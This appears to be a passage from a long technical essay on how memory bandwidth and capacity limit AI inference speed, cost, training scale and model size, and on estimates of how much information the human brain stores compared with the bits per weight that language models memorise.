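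The rule fits the evidence he had reasonably well. Groq's SRAM-based chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9. In public speed tests in 2024, Groq was two to three times as fast as the best service on NVIDIA chips. For short texts, delay between chips therefore limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Ma and Patterson also consider the latency of links more important than their bandwidth in decoding. This only partly weakens the case that memory is the main limit, because providers spread a model over many chips largely to get around each chip's slow memory.

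Faster output also costs more because it requires smaller batches. On the illustrative chip, cutting the batch from 37 users to 3 makes each user's output 2.5 times as fast and each token five times as expensive. Dwarkesh described "fast modes" from several companies that charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributed them mainly to batch size. Franzen reported that by November 2026 Anthropic offered up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. In the example, smaller batches alone would raise the cost by more than that, so Anthropic may earn less on each token, or it may use methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together.

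Customers clearly differ in how much they value speed. Erdil found that prices and speeds in 2024 fitted his model if a token's value rose with the cube of its speed. A customer with those preferences would pay almost 16 times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and would always choose Anthropic's fast mode over its standard mode.

Accepting slower responses, on the other hand, saves little. The largest possible batch on the illustrative chip already produces 2,077 tokens per second, and the ceiling is 3,200, so a "slow mode" could cut the cost per token by no more than 35%, even with unlimited memory capacity.

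### Do large providers have an advantage?

Erdil argues that the need for large batches favours large providers, because a company with many simultaneous users can sell the same output for far less than it would cost someone to run the model alone. On this view, running models tends to concentrate in a few large companies, as training already does.

The advantage of batching depends on the model and the length of the text. In the example with 5 GB caches, serving a lone user costs about 14 times as much per token as serving a user in a full batch. With negligible caches, the factor could reach about 300, and a mixture of experts could push it past the factor of 1,000 that Pope mentions.

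But the advantage levels off once a batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Erdil's own equations show no further saving beyond that point, and a provider with more users runs another copy of the model. Pope estimates that an efficient service needs to produce about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic he recalls Google reporting for Gemini. Dwarkesh objected that a thousandth of Gemini is still a lot. If each user is active for ten minutes a day and usage is spread evenly over 24 hours, a batch of 2,400 requires about 350,000 daily users. That requirement rules out hobbyists and many small firms, but leaves room for more than a handful of companies.

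Larger providers could keep another advantage because, as Pope points out, a provider with more users can run a model with more experts, each used less often, and get better answers for the same amount of arithmetic. Long texts reduce the advantage of having more users, since users can't share their caches. A firm can also fill a batch without outside customers if it has enough work for dozens of its own AI agents.

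### Is one fast model better than many slower ones?

Today's models already write far faster than people speak, so decoding speed is no obstacle if human-level AI only has to keep up with a person in conversation. People speak about 10,000 words an hour, according to the investment firm a16z. That is 3.7 tokens per second at the average of 0.75 English words per token given in MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*. Fable 5.2 writes about 28 times as fast, and each of the 37 users on the full illustrative chip still gets text at 15 times the speed of speech.

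Developers used to consider a model fast enough if it kept pace with a human reader, at about 10 tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, calls this standard obsolete because models now reason at length and work in long loops where nobody reads most of the output. The 24,000 tokens that Fable may write before it answers would take nearly two hours to read aloud. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 44 minutes per task on its main set of tests. If the standard is, say, finishing a task at least as quickly as a professional would, the number of tokens a model needs matters as much as its speed.

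Many copies can replace one fast model when the work divides into independent parts. Suppose a company has 37 documents to analyse, each requiring 30,000 tokens of output. The illustrative chip needs about two hours to analyse them one after another. If it runs all 37 together, each copy is slower, but the whole set takes about nine minutes. Searching for errors in different parts of a program or trying many approaches to a problem can work the same way. Overnight jobs suit large batches especially well because nobody is waiting for the next word.

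Extra copies help much less when each step depends on the result of the last, as in a long chain of reasoning or a search for a fault where each test determines the next. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it in less than a tenth of the time one copy would take. Packing more copies onto the same chip also slows the sequential part. With 37 copies on the illustrative chip, each runs at little more than a third of the speed it would have alone. A model that works much faster than its supervisors may also spend most of its time waiting for their decisions or for a laboratory result.

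Hardware progress has increased the number of copies of a model that can run at once more than the speed of each copy. Erdil estimates that the highest speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100 to 152 on the H100, two generations later, while the number of chips needed to reach the highest speed fell from 102 to 24.

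## Does memory limit how large a model can be?

A model needs several times as much memory during training as afterwards. Training software gives the model a batch of text and measures how badly it predicts each token. The software then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These results, one per weight, are called gradients. Another piece of software, the optimiser, uses them to adjust the weights before the next batch.

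### What training keeps in memory

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, calculates that training with Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. The software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because many adjustments are so small that 16-bit numbers would round them away. The table applies the breakdown in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) to a model with 70 billion weights.

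| Item | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| All four | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Training also has to keep the intermediate results of each layer, because the backward pass needs them. These grow with the amount of text in the batch. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, takes up 24 GB by the count above, yet *ZeRO* reports that standard software could not train it on a chip with 32 GB. Software can discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic.

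Four of the illustrative chips could just hold the 1,120 GB, with almost no room for intermediate results. Developers use far more chips than that because training requires so much arithmetic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. At 16 bytes per weight, that model's weights, gradients and averages take up 6.5 TB. If each chip had 80 GB, the cluster had about 1,280 TB. Developers can split these data across the chips, so memory capacity rarely stops them from training a larger model.

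Bandwidth is also less of a problem in training than in decoding, because training processes many tokens at once, as prefill does. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B both used batches of about 4 million tokens. To multiply two square matrices with d rows each, a chip does about 2d³ operations and moves 3d² numbers. At one byte per number, that is 2d/3 operations per byte, so the illustrative chip can reach its peak speed once d is about 940.

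Falcon-180B's developers divided the work among 4,096 chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that each chip still multiplied the data for 2,048 tokens by a 12,288-by-6,144 block of weights. At two bytes per number, this is about 1,365 operations per byte, more than twice what the illustrative chip needs.

### When more chips stop helping

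This advantage shrinks as training runs grow. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of arithmetic by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Doubling the number of weights therefore doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the total arithmetic, so the developer needs four times as many chips to finish in the same time. But if the batch stays the same size, each batch involves only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip does half as much work per batch. It multiplies smaller blocks, and moving data takes up a larger share of its time.

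Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation to find out when this becomes a serious problem. It covers four ways of dividing the work among chips, which can process different tokens, different layers, different pieces of the same weight matrix, or different experts. Each way requires its own kind of communication, and a large run works best with a mixture of them. For a run of a given size, the simulation searches for the fastest arrangement, given the bandwidth of HBM and caches and the speed and delay of the links. It assumes that training lasts three months and that no chips fail.

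With NVIDIA's H100, efficiency falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run reaches about 2 × 10^28 floating-point operations (FLOP). A model of the plain design would have around 15 trillion weights at that point. The older A100 stays efficient up to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The H100 reaches the limit sooner because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and links did, according to Epoch AI. For mixtures of experts, the H100's threshold is 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

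A developer can go past this point by buying more chips and using them less efficiently. The "latency wall", at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is different because extra chips don't help at all. Each layer involves two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and the chips must exchange results after each one. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, one batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months has room for about 1.8 billion such batches in succession. At 4 million tokens each, they add up to 7.2 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model with 360 trillion weights. Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion. In general,

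largest number of weights = (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

where 80 is 20 tokens per weight times four exchanges per layer.

### How close are the largest training runs?

The largest known training run is well below both limits. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The efficiency threshold is 21 times as high, and the latency wall is more than 20,000 times as high. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, the largest run would pass the threshold in late 2028 and reach the wall around 2033.

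The database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format (Our World in Data, *Notable AI models*), so the comparison could easily be off by a factor of two. Anthropic's models may have used much less. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan (2026) states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of them used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the same forum, replied that the largest ones could still have used more.

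### What would move the limits?

Both limits rise with the square of the training time and the square of the batch size. Training for six months instead of three would raise them fourfold. Epoch AI found that longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs seldom last more than six months because hardware and methods go out of date.

Larger batches could raise the limits much further. Beyond a "critical batch size", adding tokens to a batch does little to improve each update to the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the cube root of the number of weights, and that the number of layers grows almost as fast. The extra layers would then slow training by about as much as the larger batches speed it up. Their evidence on layers comes from models whose designers never tested whether the chosen depth was best.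 A way to build wider models with fewer layers would raise both limits.

The cube-root assumption now looks too cautious. Under the Chinchilla rule, it means that the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.33. Zhang and colleagues measured a power of 0.47 in 2024, which would raise the efficiency threshold from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise found that tokens matter much more than model size. However, this is a long extrapolation. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives batches of about 110 million tokens for 300 trillion training tokens, but *Power Lines* notes that they fitted it on a model with only 302 million weights.

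Better hardware helps most when several things improve together. In the simulation, cutting every delay to a tenth raises the H100's threshold to 10^29 FLOP, and making the links between all chips as fast as those within one server raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31. HBM bandwidth could stop mattering, because a model spread over enough well-connected chips would fit into their SRAM. At that scale, money may be the tighter limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

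### Reinforcement learning brings back the decoding problem

The analysis covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Kaplan describes how developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The model writes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the optimiser makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Writing an attempt is ordinary decoding, so memory bandwidth is again the limit.

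Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so at peak speed the illustrative chip could train the model with 100 billion weights on 16,700 tokens per second. When the chip runs that model to write a full batch of 37 long texts, it produces only 2,077 tokens per second. Writing a token therefore takes eight times as much of the chip's time as training on one, or about three times as much if training runs at a more realistic 40% of peak speed.

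With more chips, a model can generate more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes just as long. At 56 tokens per second, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes nine minutes. If every round has to finish before the next begins, about 14,500 rounds fit in three months, or about 1,450 if attempts are ten times as long. Developers can start new attempts before the slowest old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts generated by an older version of itself. A model that decodes slowly is therefore hard to improve in this way, even if it was easy to pretrain.

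### Nesov's argument about scale-up domains

Nesov argues that this dependence on decoding has limited the size of the best models. He thinks the limit depends on the memory of a scale-up domain, a group of chips linked so closely that they can act almost as one machine with pooled memory. A domain is a server with eight chips for NVIDIA's H100 and H200, and a rack with 72 or more for later generations.

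A model too large for one domain can occupy several, each with some of the layers. A token then has to pass through all the domains in turn. Nesov assumes that weights fill half of the HBM and KV caches the other half. If a domain takes T milliseconds to read all its HBM, the time for one pass through N domains is

time per pass = (N + 1) × T / 2

Each domain adds T/2 to the time per pass for reading its weights, but the caches add only T/2 in total, because each domain works on one Nth of the requests at a time. Nesov wants users to get 80 tokens per second and expects speculative decoding to triple the speed, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds per pass. NVIDIA's GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its memory (T), so a pass takes 36 milliseconds on two racks, which is within the limit, but 48 on three. At four bits per weight, two racks can serve a model with about 27 trillion weights.

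The last column of the table shows the model size that Nesov thinks each year's training compute would justify, counting all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

| Year | NVIDIA domain | HBM per domain | Time to read it | Most domains | Largest model served (trillion weights) | Model justified by training compute (trillion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
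| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 | 30 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 | 240 |
| 2029 | Feynman, eight racks | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700 | 650 |
| 2030 | Feynman, second year | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900 | 790 |

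For 2031 he projects a model with 1.4 quadrillion weights, trained with 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP, which the Feynman systems could still serve.

By these figures, memory clearly limited model size only in 2024, when training compute justified a model three to four times as large as the hardware could serve at that speed. The years in the table are somewhat early for a company with many users, because building enough racks takes time. Late in 2025, Nesov thought that OpenAI still had too few racks to offer a larger flagship model, while Google and Anthropic could use chips from Google and Amazon with 6 to 8 TB per domain. From 2028 on, he expects training compute to be the tighter limit.

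The later rows depend on several guesses. Nesov assumes that models through 2027 have eight times as many weights as they use for any one token, and that models from 2028 on have thirty times as many. That change alone contributes a factor of nearly four to the eightfold jump between 2027 and 2028. He also assumes that developers have 200 trillion tokens of distinct training text and other data, so from 2027 on they would have to repeat data and make models larger than would otherwise be best. A model at Epoch AI's latency wall would need 36 times as many tokens as he assumes they have.

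### Do the figures match current plans?

The Rubin row is still correct, but only barely. Nesov assumed slightly faster memory than NVIDIA now lists. At 19.2 TB/s, a chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its 288 GB, and a pass through four racks takes exactly 37.5 milliseconds.

For Rubin Ultra, he assumes 768 GB per processor, less than the 1,024 GB in the plans that Patel and colleagues described. With 1,024 GB, the largest model would still have about 442 trillion weights. Reading the larger memory would take 16 to 18 milliseconds at the bandwidth he expects, so only three racks would fit within the time limit instead of four.

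Delays matter more. One of Nesov's readers relayed a report that the new rack design would not be ready for Rubin Ultra. If companies had only ordinary Rubin racks in 2028, they could serve 83 trillion weights, about a third of what he projects for that year, and memory would again be the limit.

After Anthropic's disclosure, however, Nesov lowered his guess for the compute in the company's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27, as he wrote in reply to backslashN. He also halved the number of training tokens per weight that he considers best for such models, from 120 to 60. With these numbers, his method gives a model of about 16 trillion weights for 2027 instead of 30 trillion. One Rubin rack could hold it with half its memory free.

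### Can a model simply use more domains?

DeepSeek already spreads one model over many small domains. A reader pointed out to Nesov that the smallest unit DeepSeek uses for decoding with its V3 model has 320 chips in 40 servers, with about 25 TB of memory in total. DeepSeek distributes each layer's experts across the servers, so the servers all read their weights at the same time instead of taking turns as in a pipeline.

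Nesov accepts that this works for DeepSeek-V3 but doubts it would work for the largest models. Every token would have to cross the slower links between domains about twice per layer, and DeepSeek designed its model around this restriction. The delay alone seems manageable. With 100 layers and the 9 microseconds per exchange that Epoch AI assumes, it would add 1.8 milliseconds to a 37.5-millisecond pass. Real exchanges take longer because they also carry data, so the objection depends on how much longer. Nesov adds that developers would gain little from the extra weights, since his projected models already have many more weights than they use for each token.

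Developers can also accept slower output. Nesov thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had roughly 7 trillion weights and came out before there were enough large racks to serve it. By his method, such a model could generate at most 44 tokens per second on five servers of eight newer chips each, even with speculative decoding. If he is right about its size, the limit in the table depends on speed and price, and a company can exceed it when a better model is worth the slower output.

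Other readers doubted that developers would fill the available memory. Some recent Chinese models are smaller than their predecessors and perform about as well. Nesov attributes the small size of Chinese models mainly to a shortage of training compute, and he sees no reason that better small models would make large ones less useful. Another reader argued that the best number of tokens per weight rises as training runs grow, which would favour smaller models trained on more data. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable, but his estimate of it recently changed by a factor of two.

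He also doesn't expect cost to limit the number of weights, because the price of a token depends mostly on the weights in use and the KV cache. He estimates that the model with 240 trillion weights could sell for $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, about four times the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

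## How much information does the human brain store?

The human brain has human-level intelligence by definition, so its storage is an obvious benchmark for a machine's memory. Estimates of that storage run from about 125 MB to 2.5 petabytes (PB, or 1,000 TB each), a factor of 20 million. The large estimates come from counting synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other, while the small ones come from measuring how much people take in or remember.

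### Counting synapses

Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories are stored in the strengths of synapses. If a synapse can have S strengths that the brain can tell apart, it can store log2(S) bits. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, so it would store about 10^14 × log2(S) bits in total, but S is harder to estimate than the number of synapses.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated S from the sizes of synapses, because larger ones are stronger. The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. Most were on spines, tiny knobs on the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. In a few places, one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch.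 The two synapses in each pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

The spines in these pairs were almost the same size. Across 17 pairs, seven of them from two other rats, the typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083. For spines on the same fibre but different branches, it was 0.39. The largest spines had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time:

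S = ln(60) / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Twenty-six sizes correspond to 4.7 bits per synapse, or 59 TB for the whole brain. The choice of a 69% threshold hardly matters, since a stricter one of 76% still gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. The small sample and the extrapolation from one region of a rat's brain to the whole human brain are bigger concerns.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a different method. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. The lower figure accounts for some sizes being more common than others. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected measurements from several mammals, including humans. They obtained 2 to 3 bits from the volume or surface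 area of a spine and 4 to 5 bits from its length. Their results depend on how much random fluctuation in size they assume. The number of bits per synapse may also change with use. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* describes a lasting increase in another part of the rat hippocampus after electrical stimulation used as a model of learning.

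### Where the 2.5-petabyte figure comes from

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, first published in 2015, puts the human brain's storage at 10 to 100 TB. AI Impacts took this range from a 2012 article by Forrest Wickman, who described it as the usual view among computational neuroscientists. Wickman multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections (synapses) each and assumed one byte per connection, which makes 100 TB. AI Impacts' own estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would give 180 to 320 TB at one byte each. AI Impacts kept the lower range because it could not tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores.

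Wickman's highest figure, 2.5 PB, seems to come from *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, the psychologist Reber's 2010 answer to a reader's question in *Scientific American Mind*. Reber started from one billion nerve cells, about a hundredth of the usual count, with 1,000 connections each. He wrote that these could hold only a few gigabytes if each cell helped to store a single memory, but that cells combine, "exponentially increasing" the capacity to about 2.5 PB. He showed no calculation and added that nobody knows how to measure the size of a memory.

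The number of bits that synapses can store grows in proportion to the number of synapses, even though the number of joint states grows exponentially. Two synapses with 26 possible strengths each have 676 joint states, which store 9.4 bits, twice as much as one synapse.

A similar confusion may explain another large estimate, of at least a petabyte. Terrence Sejnowski, one of Bartol's co-authors, said in the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* that their work had raised conservative estimates tenfold to reach that figure. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the comparison was with an older model that had three synapse sizes. Bartol's 26 sizes are about nine times as many, but the information per synapse rises only threefold, from 1.6 to 4.7 bits. The table shows how many bits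 each synapse would have to store to reach each total.

| Source | Bits per synapse | Total for 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Karbowski and Urban, from volume or area | 2 to 3 | 25 to 38 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues | 4.1 to 4.6 | 51 to 57 TB |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 TB |
| Wickman, in AI Impacts | 8 | 100 TB |
| Sejnowski, in Kavli Foundation | 80 | 1,000 TB |
| Reber | 200 | 2,500 TB |

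To store 200 bits in its strength alone, a synapse would need about 10^60 distinguishable strengths. Nothing in the measurements supports that.

The brain could still store more than 59 TB, because it can also store information by changing which cells connect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the possible locations of a synapse as well as its possible strengths. If a synapse could have formed in any of 1,000 places, its location would add about 10 bits, and the total for the brain would triple.

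Some memory may also be stored outside synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, points out that the hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, although memories can last a lifetime. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the machinery that reads genes in the cell nucleus could hold memories, but he calls this speculation. The loss of single spines also fits Karbowski and Urban's view that memory depends on the whole population of synapses, though the fly result is harder to explain that way.

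### Measuring what people take in

Landauer (1986), in *How Much do People Remember?*, looked at what people could remember rather than at the brain's hardware. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could raise the score. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, which showed how well people could do by guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided it by the time spent studying.

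People remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than the 10^9 bits Turing guessed a machine would need to play the imitation game. Merkle considers this figure accurate only to within a factor of ten. The estimate leaves out physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and the working memory people use while thinking.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured how fast people process information, whether or not they retain it, and found rates near 10 bits per second across very different tasks. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. One record holder memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible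 orders, so the rate was about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person takes in about 0.8 GB in 30 years. Zheng and Meister assumed 100 years of life without sleep and still got less than 4 GB. They added 0.8 GB for the human genome, as if all of it helped to wire the brain. They compared the total of about 5 GB with a synaptic capacity of about 50 TB, which is 10,000 times as much.

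The rate leaves out anything that does not affect the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would produce a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

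Unconscious learning is the more serious gap, since the eyes alone send the brain up to 100 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister reply that such learning may involve very little information. Raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but the kittens had learned only that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 360, which is log2(360/40), or about 3 bits. Learning to recognise thousands of faces must take far more information than learning this one simple statistic, even if it still fits within 5 GB.

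Zheng and Meister also argue that no experiment can directly detect faster learning, because an animal can reveal what it knows at only about 10 bits per second. That goes too far, because an experimenter could show people 10,000 pictures, test them on a random 100 and estimate how much they remember in total. Skills are harder to sample this way because nobody has a list of everything a skilled person knows.

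### Capacity and content

The brain's physical capacity can be far larger than what a person has learned, and much of what a person has learned, such as old song lyrics, has no bearing on how well they reason. Similarly, a 1 TB disk filled with 1,000 copies of the same 1 GB file holds only 1 GB of information, and if the file is a list of random digits, none of that information helps to solve a problem. Synapse counts measure physical capacity and Landauer's tests measure learning, so neither shows how much information intelligence needs.

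A noisy store needs spare capacity. Suppose each stored bit has a 10% chance of being wrong when the brain reads it. With nine copies and a majority vote, the chance of error falls below 0.1%, but one bit of content takes up nine bits of capacity. Extra copies also protect a memory when individual synapses disappear.

Synapses are noisy enough for this to matter. A signal that arrives at a synapse often has no effect at all. If it succeeds with probability p, then by the formula that Bartol and colleagues use, averaging down to a variation of 0.083 takes

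n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

signals. For p = 0.1, n is about 1,300, which takes 22 minutes at one signal per second. People recall things in about a second, so the brain cannot read a single synapse to its full 4.7 bits in that time. It has to combine many synapses instead.

Learning new things also damages old memories, because both use the same synapses. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a model whose synapses have only two strengths. With many synapses, the best strategy is to let each new pattern change only a small fraction of them. The information stored then grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so 100 times as many synapses store ten times as much.

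These effects could explain much of the factor of 10,000, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that neuroscience had no established theory for measuring the information in a network's connections, and proposes one for a simple kind of network.

A small amount of information can also take a lot of memory to use. The 0.8 GB human genome guides the growth of a brain whose synapses would take 59 TB to list. Similarly, a short program can generate a large table, and a machine that needs the table must either store it or recalculate each entry as needed. So even if a person inherits and learns only 5 GB of information, a machine with the same abilities might need more working memory than that.

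### How much does one weight store?

Researchers can measure the content of a language model much more directly than that of a brain. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. If a sequence takes 1,000 bits to write down, but only 100 bits with the help of the trained model's predictions, the model has stored 900 bits. They added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

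Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits of information per weight, about 22% of their physical capacity. Doubling the size of each weight to 32 bits raised the amount stored to only 3.83 bits per weight.

The number of bits stored per weight also depends on the task and training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight when models had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per weight for small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and treats this as a lower bound. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for facts rather than random data.

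Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text first memorised examples and then, once they had no capacity left, began to replace these details with general patterns. Such patterns are closer to what intelligence needs, and a pattern can take up far less space than all the examples it covers. The number of bits a model can memorise is therefore a poor measure of how capable it is.

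A synapse's 4.7 bits and a weight's 3.6 bits measure different things. The 4.7 bits describe how many states a synapse can have, so they are comparable to the 16 bits of a weight's number format. The 3.6 bits are the information that a model can reproduce per weight, which is 22% of those 16 bits. If the brain also used 22% of its capacity, it would hold about 13 TB. The 5 GB that Zheng and Meister allow is less than 0.01% of that capacity. Either the brain uses its synapses thousands of times less efficiently than a model uses its weights, or people learn far more than behavioural tests detect.

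At 3.6 bits per weight, a language model would need about 11 billion weights to hold 5 GB and about 29 trillion to hold 13 TB. The brain plausibly stores information inefficiently, because its synapses are noisy and it often has to learn from a single experience, whereas Morris and colleagues trained their models until they could store no more. The smaller figure therefore has better support for facts and events, but the evidence is much weaker for skills and perception, which Landauer did not test.

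## Would a human-level mind fit in today's machines?

A gaming PC could hold the 5 GB that Zheng and Meister allow for everything a person inherits and learns, but the 59 TB needed for a brain's synapses would fill about 200 of the illustrative chips. So the hardware a human-level machine needs depends on whether it has to match what a brain knows or how a brain is built. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes started from what a brain knows and concluded that one gaming PC would probably be enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on LessWrong, started from synapses and estimated about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs).

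### The case for one gaming PC

Byrnes considered a machine that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, and at human speed. He asked what hardware would run it three years after the method became widely known, when engineers would have had time to make it efficient. He gave a 75% chance that a PC with NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a top gaming card in January 2023, would be enough.

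For arithmetic, he estimated that 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allowed one operation for each. The card does about 8 × 10^13 operations per second. He thinks the true requirement is much lower, because a program can do what the brain does without copying its parts. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator.

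Byrnes's memory estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its 175 billion weights take up 700 GB at four bytes each, and he guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 GB with little loss. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much as a person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, which leaves about 1 GB for the person. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that storing 100 bits per second for 25 years would also add up to 10 GB, and that rate seemed to him, if anything, too high.

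The guess about compression holds up well. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-3 could memorise about 79 GB. The assumption that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person has much less support. The same steps give 100 GB if the factor is ten, and 1 TB if a person knows as much as GPT-3. One reader objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already had all the capacity that human-level language needs.

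Ten gigabytes spread across 10^14 synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggested two reasons why the brain might need so many synapses. First, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas an image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. This explains only part of the excess, since the visual area he had in mind makes up 18% of the cortex. The second, more general reason is that a synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

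The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through all 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes had no rigorous argument that this is fast enough for human thought, but he considered it very likely. A language model that read 10 GB of weights for each token would write 100 tokens per second on this card, about 27 times as fast as people speak.

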